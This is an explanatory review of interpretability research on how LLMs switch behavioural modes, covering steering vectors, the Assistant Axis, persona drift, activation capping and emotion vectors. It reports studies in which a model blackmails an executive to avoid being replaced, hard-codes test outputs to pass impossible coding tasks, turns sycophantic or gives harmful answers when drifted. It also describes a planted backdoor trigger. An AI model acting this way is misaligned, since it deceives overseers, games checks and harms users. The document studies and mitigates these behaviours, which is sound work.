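# Finding and controlling the internal signals behind broad behavioural modes in large language models

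## What is a behavioural mode, and how is one looked for inside a model?

A behavioural mode is a pattern of conduct that a large language model keeps across many unrelated tasks and that can switch as a whole. For example, a model is usually polite, helpful and open about being an AI, whether it is writing code, drafting a condolence letter or summarising a contract, but sometimes its manner changes across all such tasks at once. The model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Researchers look for a mode inside it by asking whether the numbers the network computes between prompt and reply differ when the mode differs, and whether changing those numbers changes the mode.

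The clearest case is a model leaving its assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of three open models to push them away from their default character. According to Anthropic's account, some models then invented human backstories, claimed years of professional experience and gave themselves new names. When pushed harder, they sometimes wrote theatrical, mystical prose regardless of the prompt.

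A model can also ask for clarification instead of answering. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 100 everyday requests that called for a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question and Claude Opus 4.7 to 60, while none of the other four did so more than five times. The requests cover different topics but are all somewhat awkward, so this mode is narrower than the loss of the assistant character.

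Output language is a morally neutral mode. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a three-word Latin phrase in its training text. When the phrase follows an English passage, the model continues in French about 99% of the time. A broad mode can still be shallow. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for example, classes replying in Chinese or Japanese as low-level targets, along with replying in capitals.

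A skill, such as naming capital cities, is tied to a kind of task, while a fact is a particular piece of information, such as that Japan's capital is Tokyo. To complete "The capital city of Japan is", a model has to work out that the task is to name a city, and *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) located components in Llama-3.1-8B whose output, translated into vocabulary, gives words like "cities". The skill and the fact can both stay the same while the model's mode changes, for example to replying in French or in the voice of a pirate. Models normally pick their words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of a mode, and researchers need to measure how often the behaviour appears across many prompts.

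*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioural mode" more narrowly, to mean "a concrete way of acting within a situation", such as leaving the groceries in their bags and finding things as one goes rather than sorting them first. Liu and colleagues tested 20 such contrasts in four settings, in which the model chooses for itself, advises on daily life, advises on a task or carries out the task. The correlation between a model's profiles in two different settings averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Breadth across settings is therefore a matter of degree and has to be measured.

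### Inside the network

The network first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. Llama 3.3 70B uses 8,192 numbers per token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in this model. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token and leaves the rest in place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and editing the insides of models, write the update in two steps that amount to this:

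new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block

The running total at each token is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at any layer are called activations. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Gaperon-8B has 32 heads in each layer, and their outputs add up. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Because no token receives information from later ones, only the last token of a prompt can draw on all of it, and the model computes the next word from the vector at that token.

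Training and prompting can both set a mode. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which Lu and colleagues describe as giving the model the ability to play many characters. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it with reinforcement learning to make the assistant the default character. A system prompt is text placed before the conversation that sets a role or rules without changing the network's weights.

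### Finding a direction and changing it

A vector of 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Much of the search for modes rests on the guess that a mode corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in that space. The simplest way to find a candidate is to collect activations h on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not, and to subtract one average from the other:

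d = mean of h with the behaviour − mean of h without it

v = d / ‖d‖

This is the difference-of-means vector d. Dividing it by its length ‖d‖ gives a unit vector v, which keeps the direction and drops the size. With v in hand, a researcher can measure how far an activation points that way, push it further, or take that component out:

projection: ⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

steering: replace h with h + αv

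directional ablation: replace h with h − ⟨h, v⟩v

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that activations average (4, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new activation h = (2, 1) has a projection on v of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2v, which is (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on v is zero. Steering h with α = 3 adds 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4), and gives (3.8, 3.4), whose projection is 5. Both operations leave the part of h at right angles to v unchanged at (0.8, −0.6).

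The projection of one unit vector onto another is their cosine similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

Jalal-Kamali applied these methods to clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B. The vector v came from layer 40 activations at the last token of the prompt, on half of the 100 requests. Adding αv at every token while the model answered the other half changed the rate of clarifying questions steadily, from 0% at α = −12 to 40% at α = 0 and 86% at α = +12. A typical activation in that layer has a length of about 12, so the largest added vectors were about as long as the activations themselves. For the ablation, Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back in if it is removed at only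 one. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9, and from 23 to 5 with the two halves swapped. Removing a random direction reworded most replies but left the rate roughly unchanged.

Researchers developed the technique in 2023 and 2024. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, took many such differences and extracted their principal component, the direction along which they vary most. Nina Rimsky and colleagues (2024) instead averaged the differences over many pairs for Llama 2. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that the resulting vector is the difference of means, up to a scale factor. Early targets included truthfulness,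 refusal and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### What the other instruments can show

A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts a behaviour from activations. It can show that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but only with precautions, since a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are noise. Jalal-Kamali scored the probe only on requests it had not seen and compared the score with 200 runs on shuffled labels. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, rose from 0.63 at the bottom of the network to between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 upwards. However, a probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had written none of the replies, reached 0.72 on the same labels. Some requests are vaguer than others, and any competent model represents that, so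 a good part of the apparent signal of the coming behaviour was information about the prompt.

Separating two groups of prompts is also easier than predicting what the model will do on a given prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that tell test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.70. AUROC is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. But across individual prompts, the same scores correlated at less than 0.19 with how much the model voiced a suspicion of being tested. Sadeghi and Becker also found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for prediction was not the best one for steering.

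A probe can also miss a signal that is present in a form it has not learned to recognise. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English. Between layers 17 and 26, the probes classified the activations that follow the Latin phrase as English, even though the model was about to write French and corrupting those activations stopped it from doing so.

Activation patching goes after causes, and it takes three runs. In the clean run the prompt contains the Latin phrase and the researchers store the activations. In the corrupt run they overwrite the phrase's token vectors with noise, and the preference for French disappears. In the patched run they repeat the corrupt run but put one stored activation back, say the output of one head in layer 5, and see how much of the French returns. Kulumba and colleagues score each run by LD, the average score that the model gives to a set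 of French words minus its average for a set of English ones:

recovery = 100% × (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt)

A recovery of 100% means that restoring the piece was enough to bring back the whole preference. Patching the other way, from the corrupt run into the clean one, tests whether the piece is necessary for the switch. The result holds for the prompts tested, and it depends on how the corrupt run is made. In 6 of 10 outputs that the researchers inspected, noise had produced gibberish instead of English. Restoring the last token's activation at layer 3 recovered 1% when they used noise and 47% when they replaced the phrase with common English words, though from layer 7 upwards the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. Patching also takes a lot of compute, because each piece tested requires a separate run.

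Unlike probes and difference-of-means vectors, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. These directions are called features, and researchers name a feature by reading the passages where its weight is large.

Liu and colleagues used such features to find out what their vectors contained. For the contrast about the groceries, they built one vector from written rationales for each choice and another from the final answers. Both vectors made Llama-3.1-8B leave the bags unsorted, so counting its choices would not have shown a difference between them. But the model wrote that this felt more spontaneous and flexible when given the rationale vector, and that it was not in the mood to unpack when given the answer vector.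 The features matched these explanations, with improvisation in the rationale vector and a dismissive "I don't care" stance in the answer vector. Across all 20 contrasts, the two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37.

A feature's name is still someone's interpretation of examples, and a feature can accompany a behaviour without affecting it. *Steering Large Language Models Toward Clarification through Sparse Autoencoders* therefore ranks features by their association with clarifying questions, then keeps only those that measurably change the output.

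Researchers have to check any instrument against the model's behaviour, and when there are thousands of replies they usually use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's responses. Lu and colleagues had a judge sort replies into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still identifies itself as an AI) and none. Jalal-Kamali used a panel of six models and took the most common label among the five that had not written the reply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.893 for requests that pressed the model towards the unkind framing but only 0.533 for the plain requests, which is where the 42 clarifying questions come from. The judges also received a note on what each request was meant to test. When they relabelled a sample of replies, they reproduced 96.3% of the original labels with the note and 86.6% without it.

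A judge labels a reply from its text alone, so the label doesn't show why the model wrote it. The judge also needs a separate category for broken output, or it could mistake a broken model for one that has switched modes. The rubric in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* puts over-steered replies in their own category, such as a string of emojis that ignores the question.

### Localised in what sense?

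A signal is localised if a few directions, layers, heads or token positions carry its effect. The term means little unless it is clear which of these are few. A signal is diffuse if it acts across many tokens, layers or tasks, even if a single direction can summarise it.

One direction carried most of the effect for clarifying questions, and the vectors from the two halves of the requests had a cosine similarity of 0.82. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a stricter test on a different behaviour. Its experimenters add a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The model reports some concepts often and others rarely. If a single direction explained this difference, giving the often-detected concepts the rarely detected ones' projections onto that direction should lower their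 detection rate to that of the rarely detected concepts. The rate fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. Keeping the original projections and swapping everything else lowered it to 44.4%, so the remaining directions together mattered nearly as much as the main one.

The most useful layers depend partly on whether one is detecting a mode or steering the model with it. Jalal-Kamali's probe did about equally well over half the depth of the network. Steering can be more sensitive to the choice of layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues had the cleanest control at layers 8 to 12 of 32 and little control after layer 14. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) steered models towards particular human languages, among other things, by adding a vector at every layer and every token. For detection, they pooled information from all layers, which beat the best single layer on three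 of four hallucination benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B.

A single attention head may not perform a whole computation, though heads are an obvious place to look because the architecture already separates them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) shows attention layers spreading one computation across several heads, and the components it extracts usually span more than one head.

A signal can be compact in one of these senses and spread out in another because contributions to the residual stream add together. In the earlier example with h = (2, 1), if ten heads each add 0.3v, together they add 3v, and the result is (3.8, 3.4), as before. The whole contribution lies along one direction, so ablating that direction removes all of it. Switching off any one head removes only a tenth, so a head-by-head search finds no head that stands out. The same direction may also recur at every token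 of a long reply, in which case the signal is simple to describe but has no single location in the text.

The Latin phrase is a real case of this kind. Kulumba and colleagues traced its assembly to about ten attention heads spread over four early layers. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20 to 25%. From layer 28 onwards, however, the signal is concentrated in the last of the phrase's nine tokens. Corrupting the first eight at those layers did almost nothing, while corrupting the ninth stopped the switch to French. In the earliest layers the same information is still spread across the whole phrase, so which token carries the mode depends on the layer.

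## How do models drift away from their default assistant character?

A model can drift away from the assistant character it acquired in post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) during a conversation, even when nobody is trying to make it do so. Researchers first found directions for single traits, such as sycophancy, and then looked for one that tracks the assistant character as a whole.

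### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, automated the difference-of-means method so that it needs only a trait's name and a short description. Lambert (2026) describes the steps in his post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one for its absence. The model under study responds under both, and the researchers average its activations over the tokens of each response. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of responses. The researchers keep the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

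According to Lambert, adding a vector for "evil" with a coefficient of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical, while at 1.5 the model proposes manipulation and deception. Developers can also use the vector to predict how strongly the trait will appear in a reply, by projecting the activation at the last prompt token onto it. This lets them flag a shift before the model starts writing.

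Chen and colleagues also used the vectors during training, in a method called preventative steering. Suppose a fine-tuning set contains many flattering answers. Training on them would normally change the weights so that activations move towards sycophancy. If the researchers add the sycophancy vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning, fitting the answers requires less change to the weights in that direction. They remove the vector after training. A related method screens the data beforehand by measuring how far each training example departs from the original model's activations along the vector.

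Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that preventative steering protects models only partially. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on data showing sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, this raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy was still 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, and hallucination was at least 70% in every model. The text remained coherent, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

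Refusals did change, however. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering with the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test from 91% to 6%. The hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal in the first place, so the steering may mostly have undone that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the success rate in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes could be noise.

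It is also unclear how freely persona vectors can be combined. Lambert describes work by Feng and colleagues, who extracted ten vectors for opposite poles of five personality dimensions, such as outgoing and solitary. Vectors for different dimensions were nearly at right angles, and for nine of the ten, the measured trait changed almost linearly with the steering coefficient. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, reports that some pairs of traits interfere with each other, specifically pairs in which steering can change both traits. It concludes that persona vectors are better for showing the defaults that training has produced than for adjusting traits.

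### Persona space and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues made such a map for whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another language model's help, they compiled 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and hive. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Each role had five system prompts, and asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 responses per role. They collected another 1,200 responses for the default character, with either no system prompt or one telling the model to respond as itself.

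Lu and colleagues discarded the responses that the judge had classed as having no role-play. They averaged the middle-layer activations of the rest over all response tokens to get each role's vectors, keeping full and partial role-play separate. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

To find the main differences between characters, Lu and colleagues extracted the principal components of the role vectors. They call the space these components span "persona space". Each component is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In Gemma, 4 components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

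These are small numbers for models with thousands of dimensions, but averaging over many responses had already removed most of what distinguishes one reply from another. The few persona components that describe character explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 assistant responses to ordinary chats. Most of the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

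The first component has much the same meaning in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant is 3% of the way in from the evaluators' end. On the next nine components it is somewhere in the middle. The second component differs between models. In Qwen and Llama it runs from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

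Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis without relying on the component analysis:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

The contrast vector is another difference-of-means vector, calculated by subtracting the mean activation for all other characters from the mean for the default assistant. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity to the first principal component was above 0.71 in each model. Lu and colleagues recommend using the contrast vector for other models, because that component may not separate the assistant from the other characters there.

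Pushing activations away from the assistant end of the axis produced the invented biographies and mystical prose described earlier, while pushing towards it made models harder to manipulate. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the assistant end substantially reduced this rate, and in most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that the axis was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction in two smaller models, which suggests that it doesn't simply represent refusal.

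Some of this structure seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues added the axis to base models, which have only been pretrained, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions shifted towards therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and away from spiritual callings. Post-training may then have added other associations, such as being an AI, to a direction that already represented helpful humans.

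A model playing a role still keeps much of the assistant. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B across three settings: the default assistant, four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and requests for a story. In the middle layer they examined, 44 of the features they retained were prominent in both the assistant and the roles, while 7 were prominent in both the assistant and the stories. Amplifying certain early-layer features made the model interrupt a role to discuss how it would play it. A character's position on the Assistant Axis summarises how far it differs from the default, but doesn't show which parts of the default are still active.

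### Drift during a conversation

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean a model moving away from its assistant character during a conversation. The term means nearly the opposite in research on simulated characters. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), for example, it refers to a model gradually losing its assigned role, usually reverting to the default assistant.

To find out when models drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each and no system prompt for the models under study. For each turn, they projected the reply's average activation onto the Assistant Axis. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like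 and philosophical conversations, they moved well towards the role-playing end. The pattern held for all three models studied, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

The model's position was low with messages such as demands that it reflect on its own workings, disclosures of emotional distress, and requests to write in a particular author's voice. Technical questions and requests for a checklist kept the model near the assistant end.

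Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest user message and less on where the model was before. They turned 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The summaries explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

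That counts against the idea that a model, once out of character, simply stays that way. But neither figure is conclusive. If a user asks for one checklist after another, the model's position barely changes between turns, and the small changes may be noise that no message could predict. The high figure has a different weakness, because the tenth message of an intimate conversation reflects the nine exchanges before it.

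In one case study, Qwen took on the character of an insider-trading broker and consistently gave unethical information. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns but still misbehaved in the other half, even though its position on the axis looked normal.

A better test keeps the last message fixed and varies what came before. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho*, using recordings of real coding sessions, some hours long. They copied a session up to some point and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, then asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model might answer that it has no preferences after the filler, but name Python after the session. On a 0-to-3 scale of how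 assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after a representative session.

So earlier conversation can change a model's manner even when the latest message is identical. Ding and colleagues often found the shift at the earliest point they measured, and it usually survived compaction, the step in which a coding tool condenses a long history into a shorter one. Shuffled or unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, so the shift did not depend on the particular session. These findings qualify the stability that Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations of at most 15 turns. However, naming a favourite language is a far milder departure than inventing a childhood, and Ding and colleagues measured replies, not activations, so their results leave open whether the models moved along the Assistant Axis.

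The two sets of results are consistent if drift persists through the conversation text. A language model of this kind carries over only the conversation from one turn to the next, and every new reply draws on it. Old messages can keep the model out of character while they remain in its context, and new ones can outweigh them. Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange containing a reminder of the assistant's identity and a sample of the expected format, which restored the original manner in nearly all the models they tested. Their placebo exchanges suggest that much of this effect came from a general reset of tone, and less from the reminder itself.

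Models also differ in how suddenly they change. Danilov and colleagues identified features that separate the detached assistant from an immersed, theatrical way of writing. When users expressed strong emotions, the assistant sometimes slipped into the immersed mode without being asked to role-play. Gemma-3-4B did so immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B shifted over several turns.

Drift matters mainly because a model may behave harmfully once it is out of character. In one simulated conversation, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality. To measure the risk, Lu and colleagues built 2,750 opening exchanges from 275 roles and 10 harmless questions, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. Openings further from the assistant end led to more harmful answers, with a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model.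 An opening's position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm.

Much of the rest depends on which character the model has adopted. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon leads to more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end of the axis were very rarely harmful, so the axis is more useful for recognising when a model is probably safe than for telling a harmless character from a dangerous one.

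### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift by setting a floor under the projection onto the Assistant Axis. With v as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ (tau) as the floor, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is already at τ or above, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the rule adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. In the earlier example, v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), so the projection is 2. With τ = 3, the minimum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the rule adds 1 × v and moves h to (2.6, 1.8). The new projection is 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. An activation at (3.8, 3.4), with a projection of 5, stays where it is, whereas ordinary steering would move both activations by the same amount.

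The name "capping" is slightly misleading for a rule that sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies these methods to a model's written reasoning, distinguishes a cap, which stops a projection from rising above a threshold, from a floor, which stops it from falling below one. A stricter threshold has a stronger effect but alters more activations.

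Lu and colleagues chose the floor by examining the projections of 912,000 responses from both the default assistant and other characters. The best compromise was the 25th percentile, which is roughly where the average assistant response lies. Correcting a single layer was not enough, so they capped 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and 16 in Llama (56 to 71 of 80) at every token.

With these settings, harmful answers to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly. Emotional intelligence was worth testing because holding a model to a professional manner might have made it cold. When Lu and colleagues replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages, the capped models still offered support but encouraged the users to seek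 out other people.

Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and floors and picked the best one using the same tests, so their results may somewhat overstate how well the method balances safety and ability. A 60% fall from starting rates of 65% to 88% also still leaves the model giving harmful answers to roughly 26% to 35% of these prompts.

If the assistant character depended on a single value set once in the middle of the network, correcting it at one layer should be enough. Because many layers have to be capped, later layers probably keep writing to the axis, as they did to the direction for clarifying questions when Jalal-Kamali removed it. The signal is localised in that one direction per layer gives useful control, but the intervention has to cover a band of layers and every token. Lu and colleagues doubt that a straight line captures everything about the assistant, and think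 that some of the character may reside in the weights without showing up in the activations.

The models tested were also mid-sized, open and without reasoning training (Qwen had its thinking mode switched off). They are therefore quite different from the reasoning models people commonly use.

### Other languages and other remedies

A replication in other languages supports the existence of the axis but makes capping look less likely to transfer between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one. Similarities for the other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise can't explain most of the Swahili gap, since two separate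 Swahili extractions had a cosine similarity of 0.886. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one, although a language model did all the translations and no native speakers checked them.

A floor calibrated on English would alter the average default activations in all 30 other languages, because their projections onto the English axis fall below it. A low projection need not mean that the model is less like its default assistant in Swahili, for example, because the Swahili axis may point in a different direction. The English direction seems to carry over to other languages better than the floor does. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant end in nine languages, using a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis. Strong steering towards the assistant end reduced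 the rate by similar amounts with either axis.

Other rules for correcting only the tokens that need it have also worked well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts telling them to be dishonest or dismissive, and used steering to restore honesty and compassion. They trained a classifier to find the boundary between good and bad activations. One of their methods moves any token below the boundary to a fixed target on the good side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so the worst tokens move furthest. With a boundary at 3, reflection would move h = (2, 1), whose projection is 2, to (3.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4. Capping would raise the projection only to 3.

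Both methods recovered most of the lost honesty and compassion. Adding the same vector to every token did too, but it damaged general abilities more and made the models repeat themselves in long conversations. Reflection preserved abilities best. Correcting one layer was enough here, unlike with capping. The comparison is loose, because Herbster and colleagues targeted single traits and pushed activations past the boundary, while Lu and colleagues targeted a whole character and stopped at the floor.

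Developers can also try to make the character more stable through training, which avoids intervening every time the model runs. Lambert reports that fine-tuning on examples of a personality has been more robust than prompting for it and has outperformed activation steering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such training for Reflection's model Beam. Its developers first fine-tuned it on sample conversations about its identity, half of them with a generic system prompt so that the character would not depend on a particular prompt. They then used reinforcement learning on questions about who the model is, including hostile attempts to change its identity, and a judge scored the answers. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) instead describes protecting the default character while a model learns something else, by penalising changes in its behaviour under a default prompt.

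## Do emotion-like and self-monitoring signals change behaviour across tasks?

Much of a model's internal activity carries the content of its task, such as the numbers in a sum. Some of it may instead alter how the model works on any task, for example how cautiously it proceeds. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, compare such signals to neuromodulators, brain chemicals that change the working of many circuits at once. Their example is serotonin, which affects confidence, sensitivity to risk and mental flexibility but carries no information about a particular task. They describe activation steering as "a form of artificial neuromodulation".

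The comparison with neuromodulators suggests looking for a signal that changes behaviour across unrelated tasks while leaving the model's knowledge intact. It describes the mechanism less closely, because a neuromodulator changes how strongly neurons respond to their other inputs, whereas steering adds a vector to the residual stream, which also carries the content of the task. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the consciousness researchers Dehaene and Naccache also point out that Claude has nothing like the brain-stem mechanisms that regulate alertness in animals.

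### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for signals in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that change behaviour across many situations, as emotions do in people. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the emotion word or its synonyms. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, took the mean for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of unrelated features of the text.

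The resulting vectors respond to the meaning of a passage as well as its wording. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg increased the projection on the "terrified" vector in the later layers, although the user sounds equally cheerful at both doses.

The vectors' arrangement resembles the one psychologists have found for human emotions. The first principal component separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The second separates intense from subdued ones and correlates at 0.66 with human ratings of arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar circular arrangement, found using 211,000 emotion-labelled texts. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports emotion directions that were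 spread across layers and carried over to eight datasets in five languages. Sofroniew and colleagues attach little importance to the arrangement, since even a simple numerical summary of the stories might reproduce it.

Steering provides better evidence that the vectors affect behaviour. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned a new system would soon replace it and the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 0.05 times the typical length of an activation raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of the model for this test because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never attempted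 blackmail.

The same two vectors also changed how often the model cheated, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs, on seven coding tasks where no legitimate solution could pass the tests. The cheating rate rose from about 5% with "desperate" subtracted at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% with it added at the same strength. Going from subtracting "calm" to adding it, also at a strength of 0.1, lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

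However, adding "calm" also made the model more sycophantic, as did adding "happy" or "loving". Subtracting any of the three made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence. With "loving" added, the model told the user that their art was a profound gift.

The "happy" and "sad" signals both made blackmail less common, so the effects also don't depend simply on whether an emotion is positive or negative. The "angry" signal made blackmail more common at low strength. At high strength it made blackmail less common, but only because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. The blackmail rate can therefore fall even when the model behaves worse.

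Steering also changed the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens describing an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. The added vectors were ten times as strong as in the blackmail test. Across 35 vectors, those that better predicted preferences without steering also shifted them more when added (a correlation of 0.85). For truthfulness and sentiment, by contrast, Sadeghi and Becker found directions that were good for prediction but not for steering.

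### A lasting state or the text at hand?

The emotion vectors mostly follow the text, whereas a person who has had bad news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. During the user's message, the vectors reflect the emotion in that message, and at the colon after "Assistant" they switch to the tone of the coming reply. Projections at that colon had a correlation of 0.87 with projections in the reply, compared with 0.59 for projections at the end of the user's message. The same directions also represent the emotions of other speakers and of characters in stories.

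Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a lasting signal by generating dialogues in which a character hides an emotion or talks about something else. They trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. Its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the probe barely responded to ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

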